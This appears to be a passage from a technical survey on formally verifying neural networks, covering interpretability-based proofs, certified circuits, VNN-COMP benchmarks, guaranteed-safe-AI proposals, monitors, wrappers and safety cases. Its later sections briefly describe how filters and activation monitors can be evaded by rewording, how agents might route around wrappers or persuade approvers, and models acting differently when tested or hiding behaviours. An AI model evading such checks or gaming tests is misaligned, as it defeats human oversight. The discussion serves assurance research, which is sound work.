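The simplification in the last two rows comes from understanding that the head's scores depend almost entirely on the number being attended to. A rank-1 matrix therefore nearly reproduces the whole table of scores, whose largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. In models where this ratio was higher, and the rank-1 explanation therefore more faithful, the simplified proofs tended to certify a higher accuracy at the same length.

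The proofs' advantage over exhaustive checking grows with input length. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 4 × 10⁴⁴ operations. The proof based on three distinct numbers certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

None of this requires the model to be piecewise linear. The models have no activation function, and the argument about three distinct numbers uses only the fact that exponentials are positive. But the proofs require someone to work out how the model performs its task. Gross and colleagues had to devise 102 proof strategies for a model that finds the largest number in a list.

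### How small errors add up

The main obstacle to proofs about longer computations is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless" error. An explanation always leaves out some small, irregular part of the weights. Ten errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but if nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

The researchers' conference slides, also titled *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), give an example from the attention scores, which come from a product of four matrices. After removing the simple part of the product, the researchers measured the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the remainder. Only differences matter because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The true value is about 1.8, but bounding the product one matrix at a time gives 97, which is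 too loose to be useful for a proof. Multiplying the matrices out gives the exact value but requires the computation that the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is no short explanation for why errors don't accumulate in many networks. If so, better explanations won't remove the problem. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but a verifier based on such estimates would no longer be sound.

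### Adding feed-forward layers

Two follow-up studies applied the approach to small networks with ReLU layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. The attention weights are fixed at ½, so the difficult part is a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron mainly computes the ReLU of a cosine wave, and the waves' phases φ are spread roughly evenly. The layer's output is therefore close to an integral, in the same way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

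∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Here c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The curve under the integral has a slope of at most 2 once the linear part of ReLU is set aside, which limits how far each rectangle can be from it. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the approximation error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, but the actual errors were 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, though it doesn't prove that the model answers correctly.

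This explanation does depend on a property of ReLU, namely that ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z) for any positive r. The neurons' inputs also contain a factor that varies with a − b, and Yip and colleagues use this property to move it outside the ReLU. GELU and SiLU don't have the property, so a similar model with either of them would need a different derivation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. The verifier builds an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. This network treats all correct answers symmetrically, so running it on one pair shows how far the correct answer outscores the others on every pair. The verifier then bounds the difference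 between the idealized and real networks, and counts the pairs for which that difference is too small to change the answer. The symmetry comes from relabelling the terms of a sum, so it would hold for any activation function.

The method certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks but certified nothing for about half. It took about a third as long as trying every input. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks where it failed and found that many didn't fit the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% for all 100. Experiments that altered parts of a network had not ruled out this explanation, and they gave similar results even on a network that it could not describe. A failed proof is weaker evidence, however, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was translated into a proof.

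Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods in *Evaluating Explanations* and consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take many qualities of a good explanation into account. Jaburi also co-wrote the study of group operations, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

These proofs were all designed by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic version based on crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that describe a model's activations at many layers with a single set of features. If K is the most a layer can magnify the difference between two inputs, the error after that layer is at most K times the previous error plus the new error the layer adds. When K is 2, an error of 0.01 can grow to 5.12 over nine layers, even if no layer adds new error. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting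 bound was informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted on average for 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron's input. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80%, while the reconstruction error rose by about 20%. Part of the error bound replaces |ReLU(x)| with |x|, which is also valid for GELU and SiLU.

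### Certified circuit discovery

Researchers usually find circuits by removing components and checking on sample inputs whether the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample-based check with a verifier. They certify two kinds of agreement between a circuit and the full network:

- **Input robustness** means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input close to the chosen examples. The removed components have fixed values, usually zero.
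- **Patching robustness** means that the outputs stay within δ on the chosen examples when the removed components take any values that they could have on a whole set of inputs.

The check for input robustness bounds the difference between the network and a copy that contains only the circuit, much as Ladner and Althoff do for language-model layers and transcoders.

A circuit should also be small, and the paper defines "minimal" in four ways. Suppose a circuit's three components contribute x, y and −y to an output that should equal x. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it is "locally minimal", but it isn't "subset-minimal", because the last two can be removed together. The weakest of the four definitions requires only that at least one component is indispensable, and the strongest requires that no valid circuit has fewer components.

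The basic algorithm starts with the full network and checks the components one by one, removing each if the verifier can still prove agreement without it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never break the agreement. Under certain conditions, requiring both kinds of robustness ensures that adding components can't break it. To get closer to the smallest possible circuit, another algorithm searches for small groups of components that can't all be removed together. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so no valid circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group.

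They tested the method with α,β-CROWN on four small ReLU networks for images. In the digit network the components are single neurons, and in the other three they are convolutional filters, which detect a small pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares circuits found from samples with circuits certified for input robustness.

| Task | Components | Size, from samples | Share that were robust | Size, certified | Time to certify |
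|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger, but their size depends on keeping the input set small. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 components, too many to explain much. On the three classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class. For digits, the circuit's score can differ from the network's by up to 2, so the two might still choose different digits.

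The definitions don't mention ReLU, and α,β-CROWN accepts other activation functions. With curved activations, more queries would probably end without an answer. When that happens, the algorithm can keep the component in question, which leaves a larger circuit that is still certified as robust. Minimality is harder to guarantee, because that requires showing that the circuit fails without the component. The largest network tested has 72 components, and none of the networks is a transformer.

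### Changing the model to make it checkable

Besides removing layer normalization from a GPT-2-sized model, Somani makes other changes to prepare it for verification. Sparsemax replaces softmax, and LeakyReLU replaces GELU. LeakyReLU has two linear pieces because it leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. Somani then replaces the query-key multiplication in selected attention heads with small programs, which choose where to attend using fixed rules about the tokens' identities and positions. These heads keep the matrices that determine what information they move.

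The table shows the loss on held-out web text after each change. The loss in the last row is the natural log of the reported perplexity.

| Model | Loss | Increase over ordinary GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 3.134 | – |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| The same without layer normalization | 3.206 | 0.072 |
| The same with program heads | 3.241 | 0.107 |

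Sparsemax accounts for most of the increase before the programs are installed, while LeakyReLU adds almost nothing. Training from the start with a piecewise-linear replacement for normalization raised the loss by 0.184, compared with 0.0087 when the normalization layers were removed after training.

The main task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Only the scores of the single and double quotation marks count, so the circuit can pass even if the full model would prefer a different token. Somani checks four properties:

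1. **Equivalence:** on every listed prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
2. **Invariance:** changes that don't matter for the task, such as different text inside the quotation, don't affect the choice.
3. **Necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing it changes the choice.
4. **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every entry of the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

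Without a final normalization layer, a short formula is enough to prove robustness. The scores of the two quotation marks are affine functions of the final vector. Suppose one score leads by m, and the absolute differences between the two scores' weights sum to S. The choice then stays the same as long as every entry of that vector changes by less than m/S. For a lead of 0.03 and a sum of 2, the limit is 0.015.

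The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from there to one program head, and from the head to the output scores. All four properties hold for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the smallest safe change to the final vector is 0.01515. The whole check took 67 seconds. For any given prompt, the program head's choice is fixed and each LeakyReLU is on a known side of zero, so the verifier can compute the scores with exact fractions. An earlier encoding, which gave a solver the whole circuit as constraints, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt.

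### Where the approach failed

Somani first tried to find exact circuits in the model without installing programs. On the quotation task, a circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right. A second task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, uses the same procedure with different symbols but proved much harder. One circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and the next got 255. A third got all 512 prompts right in a larger test, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplifies the model. Somani hasn't yet built a bracket circuit with program heads at this scale.

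Installing a program doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In models with about 8,000 parameters, retraining after the replacement restored the correct answers, but the models had learned to produce them without the programs. Somani added a penalty for doing so, and the computation moved to another attention head. The method worked only after he also replaced that head and penalized the model for answering correctly when the programs were removed, either individually or together.

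The same technique failed on the GPT-2-sized model. Before any program was installed, the model already had a route around the two heads chosen for replacement, and it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both removed. Somani therefore froze all the other weights and trained only the matrices inside the program heads. Those matrices have no effect when the heads are removed, so training them cannot create a new route. But it doesn't remove the existing one, and the finished model still gets 1,256 prompts right without its program heads.

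The proof thus covers one of at least two ways the model can produce the answer. The full model also answers all 1,280 prompts correctly, but Somani established this by running the model, not as part of the formal proof about the circuit.

### What a proof of this kind covers

The proof is about a rebuilt circuit and doesn't carry over to the original model or to prompts outside the list. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample for one such prompt, a short synthetic input. The verifier uses exact fractions, while the running model rounds its results. On the prompts tested, the two sets of scores differed by at most about a hundred-millionth, but this measurement doesn't prove that the difference stays that small on every processor.

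Running the circuit on each prompt in a finite list would already answer most questions about its choices. The formal method adds exact arithmetic and a guarantee that covers infinitely many changes to the final vector. These changes happen after the circuit has run, so they don't correspond to rewording the prompt.

This result doesn't depend much on straight pieces, because each prompt is a single point and the verifier never has to bound LeakyReLU over a range of inputs. With GELU, it could instead bound the function's value numerically at each point, which would prove the choice whenever one score leads by a clear margin. LeakyReLU allows exact fractions, and removing the final normalization gives the simple robustness formula. Somani suggests that program heads might also work in ordinary models trained with softmax, because the verifier never encodes the attention heads outside the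 circuit, but he hasn't tested this.

Training a model for checkability can help more when the verifier has to reason about many inputs at once. In Somani's smallest models, a quotation circuit with piecewise-linear normalization needed about 113,000 logical constraints per connection. Removing the normalization reduced this to 66,000, and replacing the attention heads with programs reduced it to 31,000. Removing the normalization also made the verifier's answers more reliable. After one retraining, the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the 128 inputs in a robustness test of the version with normalization, while a version without it passed on all of them.

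Using LeakyReLU from the start appears to have almost no downside at this size. Program heads take more work, because someone has to specify the task and find a rule that performs it exactly. So far this has worked for choosing between two quotation marks.

A developer who doesn't want to alter the model can still use a solver to test a proposed explanation. Somani trained a small ReLU network to match an existing circuit's choices on a limited set of inputs, then compared the network with a short program meant to describe the circuit. For quotation marks, the program agreed with every example used to select it. But the solver found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which they differed. The circuit chose a single quotation mark, and the program chose a double one.

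## What this means for assuring frontier models

Many researchers study heads, layers and circuits in the hope of eventually giving guarantees about whole frontier models. A pessimistic argument holds that this is impossible:

1. Frontier models are not piecewise linear.
2. Exact guarantees need piecewise linearity.
3. Therefore nobody can have exact guarantees about frontier models.

Open-weight frontier models are not piecewise linear. The squared ReLU in Nemotron 3 is curved on its active side, and attention and normalization would break piecewise linearity whatever the activation function. Developers of closed models could be using something else, but a piecewise-linear model could not use query-key products, and no published design of that kind competes with transformers at scale.

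Exact guarantees require piecewise linearity only if "exact" means having an affine formula for a whole region. Given enough time, a verifier can still answer any yes-or-no query about a smooth network on a bounded set, as long as the answer has some margin. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy figures for softmax models that have no linear regions.

Assurance rarely needs exactness. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a model's probability of giving some forbidden output stays below 1% on a set of inputs. If the true maximum is 0.2%, a sound upper bound of 0.9% proves this without the exact figure, but a bound of 3% is too loose. Losing exact methods therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee, but a guarantee still requires tight enough bounds and a property that someone can write down. Neither is available for a whole frontier model today.

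### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best public evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers receive the same networks, queries and time limits. The largest ReLU network in the 2025 report (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all of them, proving 17 properties and refuting one. In 2026 it proved all 18, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved 16.

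The table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN settled, either way, on this and five other benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled, 2025 | Settled, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 (ReLU) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks (ReLU) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators, some with a vision transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
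| CIFAR-100 classifiers (ReLU) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers (ReLU) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with 67 million parameters is manageable when only two inputs vary, and changing one pixel of a photograph may leave most of VGGNet-16's neurons stable. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the pixel changes, so the perfect score on VGGNet-16 doesn't show that verifiers can handle large input changes on a network of that size.

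The CIFAR-100 classifiers and the vision transformers allow a fairer comparison. Their benchmarks use images of the same size, allow 100 seconds per query, and exclude queries that basic bound propagation could prove. In 2026, α,β-CROWN refuted 33 of the CIFAR-100 properties and proved 127 of the other 167, or 76%. It proved 62% of the vision-transformer properties, although those networks are roughly 40 times smaller and use batch normalization instead of LayerNorm. The networks were also trained differently, so attention may not explain the whole gap. The CIFAR-100 total rose by 31 in a year while the vision-transformer total fell by two, but the images may not have been equally hard in both years.

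Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer properties in 2026, but this is probably not a breakthrough. The benchmark's developers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, and Ladner and colleagues list ten incorrect results for it on other benchmarks.

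Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and about 40 million times as many as the vision transformers.

### Would an all-ReLU frontier model be verifiable?

Replacing every SwiGLU layer in a frontier model with an ordinary ReLU layer wouldn't make the model piecewise linear, because attention and normalization aren't piecewise linear either. The vision transformers in GenBaB's experiments already combine ReLU layers with attention, though with simpler normalization, and verifiers struggle with them even though they are a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

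If the developer also found piecewise-linear substitutes for attention and normalization, a complete verifier would exist and could answer every query after finitely many splits. But 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, applied to 1,000 tokens, contain a billion neuron states. Even if tight bounds fixed all but one in 10,000 of them, the remaining 100,000 would allow 2^100,000 combinations, a number with about 30,000 digits. A verifier might need to examine only a tiny fraction of these, but nobody has shown this for a network of this kind.

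Worst-case counts have been misleading before. In 2017, Reluplex spent days on one property of the 300-neuron drone networks and could not settle it for some of them. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries in the competition's version of that benchmark, within a limit of 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN settled many of them in about two seconds. Better hardware explains part of this improvement, and better bounds and splitting rules explain much of the rest.

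How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. ReluSplitter rewrites a ReLU network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries in a benchmark built this way, and in 2026 it settled all 120 queries in a new set. A developer could use a similar trick to avoid scrutiny, or could invite scrutiny by training a network to be easier to verify.

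Training networks to be verifiable works, but it greatly reduces their accuracy. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses image classifiers trained with some of the best methods for producing certifiable networks. At a perturbation of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider of two such networks classified 85.4% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 60.3%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same task. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.7% and the certified share to 34.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries still had no answer after 1,000 seconds each. Replacing GELU with LeakyReLU, in contrast, had almost no effect on the performance of Somani's language model. A developer who wants proofs therefore gives up much less by changing the activation function than by training for tight bounds.

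### Deciding what to prove

A robustness property is easy to write down. If an image x₀ belongs to class c, the verifier has to show that

score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every other class j and every x within ε of x₀.

Engineers can write similar formulas when they know what each input means. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. One type of property requires the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs. A newer version of the competition's specification language lets a query refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network, but every property is still a statement about numbers.

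"The model doesn't deceive its user" has no such formula. One attempt might be to require that, in every conversation, if the model represents a claim as false, its replies don't lead the user to believe that claim. To turn this into a verification query, someone would have to define a function from internal vectors to the model's beliefs, a model of how replies change a person's beliefs, and the set of all conversations. A researcher could use a trained classifier as the function from vectors to beliefs. A verifier might then prove something about the classifier, but the result would concern deception only if the classifier identified beliefs correctly in every case the proof covers.

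Text also makes even simple properties harder to verify. A box around a prompt's vectors fixes the number of tokens, so it excludes any rewording that is even one token longer. The model also generates its output one token at a time, so a 100-token answer takes 100 runs, and each token it picks becomes part of the next input. A proof that an answer starts with "No" therefore doesn't cover the rest of it, and a proof about the entire answer has to cover every continuation the model could sample.

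The competition's safeNLP benchmark avoids some of these problems by using sentence embeddings, which here represent a sentence of any length as a list of 30 numbers. Its developers reworded each sentence in many ways, computed the embeddings and took the smallest box that contained them all. Two small ReLU networks classify the embeddings. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. The verifier must check whether the network assigns the correct class to every point in a box.

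The first network is the closest the competition comes to testing honesty, since a chatbot has to recognise this question before it can reliably answer it truthfully. But a proof covers only the recognition, not the chatbot's reply or the much larger network that computes the embeddings, and a new rewording might fall outside the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved only 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662, even though the developers had trained both networks to resist attacks within such boxes. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

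### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to get guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification. The certificate can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, co-wrote the paper.

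Advocates of verification may want to check a frontier model's output rather than its weights. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro draw on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules and the recipient runs it only if the proof is valid. A frontier model could write both the program and the proof. The checker would examine only those, so the model's activation functions wouldn't matter. This answers the pessimistic argument well when the output is a program, a circuit design or a control rule. It doesn't help with open-ended advice, because there is usually no formal rule for the advice to obey.

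The Cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP contains small working examples of the whole approach. It covers control tasks that describe the system's state with two to six numbers. Each task combines the system's dynamics, the safety constraints and the controller into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A proof covers every state in a bounded space, not just small neighbourhoods of sampled states. In both years α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

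A related benchmark, which checks whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, shows the main weakness. Its developers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier would only have to handle ReLUs. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, but its 68 proofs apply to this approximation, and a real drone could behave differently.

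Andrew Dickson generalised this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs about the physical world are only as good as the models and measurements behind them, and that these are far too poor for the threats that worry people most. For example, whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on biology that nobody can fully simulate. Advocates can reply that a conservative model need not be complete. A rule that a laboratory machine must never synthesise any sequence on a given list does not require a model of the human body, although it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

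Dickson's objection is strongest where harm depends on human beliefs or poorly understood biology. It is much weaker for software and engineered machines, where people already write specifications and rely on physical models.

### Certificates for monitors and wrappers

A more modest proposal is to certify the parts around the frontier model and leave the model itself unverified. The safeNLP developers suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. Verification is practical for classifiers this small. In 2026, two verifiers settled all 1,080 queries, with a limit of 20 seconds per query. But small classifiers are worse at interpreting language than the models they guard, so an attacker may find a request that the filter misclassifies and the larger model interprets correctly.

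A monitor that reads the large model's internal vectors has access to more of the information that model represents. If the monitor raises an alarm when a weighted sum of a vector's entries exceeds a threshold, Somani's robustness formula applies to it, whatever activation functions the model uses. For example, if the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.6 and the absolute weights add up to 20, changing each entry by less than 0.03 cannot turn off the alarm. But rewording a prompt can move the vector much further. Ladner and Althoff's boxes around GPT-2's paraphrases had a median radius of 0.69.

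Wrappers written in ordinary code offer firmer guarantees. A payment system can require human approval for any transfer above $100, whatever the model outputs. Programmers can verify this rule with standard methods, without analysing the neural network. The guarantee fails if the agent can reach the money by another route or persuade a person to approve the transfer. The rule also allows a hundred transfers of $99 unless the system separately limits the total.

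These certificates limit what a system can do without changing what it tries to do. That may be enough for an agent with narrow permissions. But when a model writes code, advises governments or helps train its successor, many harmful actions look like ordinary ones, and a wrapper can't tell them apart with a simple rule.

### Cheaper proofs

AI systems now prove research-level theorems and write versions of the proofs that a proof checker accepts. The checker is a comparatively small program, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This could remove one of the largest costs of formal methods, specialist labour.

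Vibecheck is early evidence for verification in particular. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 2026 it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, which many researchers have developed over several years. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for Vibecheck. This good record doesn't prove that the program is sound, because a false "proved" result usually comes to light only when another tool finds a counterexample.

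AI systems could also help with proofs based on interpretability. Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies by hand, and an AI system could try thousands. It might also find tighter bounds for SwiGLU or normalization, or write a verifier together with a machine-checked proof of its soundness. Each of these would make a proof less work to produce, provided a reasonably short one exists.

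Some networks may not have such a proof. If thousands of small errors cancel for no particular reason, as Gross and colleagues suspect, even a better mathematician won't find a short explanation. NP-hardness also applies to AI systems, but it doesn't rule out their doing well on the networks people care about.

People also still have to choose which theorem to prove. A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem matters, so it would accept a proof that a model never prints the word "bomb". An AI system can propose a formal definition of deception, but someone has to judge whether it matches what people mean. If the system proposing the definition is also the one under suspicion, a valid proof gives little assurance until a person or another trusted system has examined the theorem statement.

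### What safety cases rest on instead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

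Developers currently support such arguments mainly with tests. The system cards they publish with new models report evaluations of dangerous capabilities, attempts by experts to break the safeguards, and audits for deception or sabotage. Developers also use interpretability as supporting evidence and continue monitoring after release. No published system card appears to contain a sound bound on the behaviour of a whole frontier model.

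Tests can support strong statistical claims. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But this bound doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker who searches for failures, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

VNN-COMP results show how much the search method matters. SobolBox looks for counterexamples mainly by sampling inputs and improving the most promising ones. In 2025 it reported 795 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties as true, but α,β-CROWN refuted 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of those reports were wrong. SobolBox's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that follows gradients, did much better in 2026. It found counterexamples to 662 properties, as many as α,β-CROWN.

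The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its developers made hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple found none of them in 2026, and α,β-CROWN found 45. Testers would face a similar problem with a frontier model that had a deliberately hidden behaviour, and no current verifier can search such a model.

A sound bound could still replace individual pieces of test evidence. Suppose a safety case relies on a filter that caught 95% of 1,000 known attacks. For each attack it caught, a verifier could check whether the filter would also catch every other input in a box around it. If this succeeded for 39% of the 1,000 attacks, roughly the share of safeNLP properties that hold, the developer could report that the filter caught 95% of the attacks as written and would catch 39% of them even if an adversary made any small change within the box.

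Bounds could also help when developers test one version of a model and deploy another, such as a compressed copy with less precise weights. If a verifier proved that the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.1 on a set of inputs, every test result on that set with a wider margin would also hold for the deployed version. Likewise, if a developer argues that a model is safe because some feature in a replacement network stays off, the argument should include a certified bound on the replacement's error. Current bounds, which cover single layers of small models, are too loose for this.

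An assessor would also need a way to check the certificate. In 2025 every property in SoundnessBench was false, yet one established verifier reported 18 of them as proved and another reported 12. The competition's organizers want to require verifiers to supply proofs that other programs can check. For use in a safety case, such a proof would also have to account for rounding in the deployed model.
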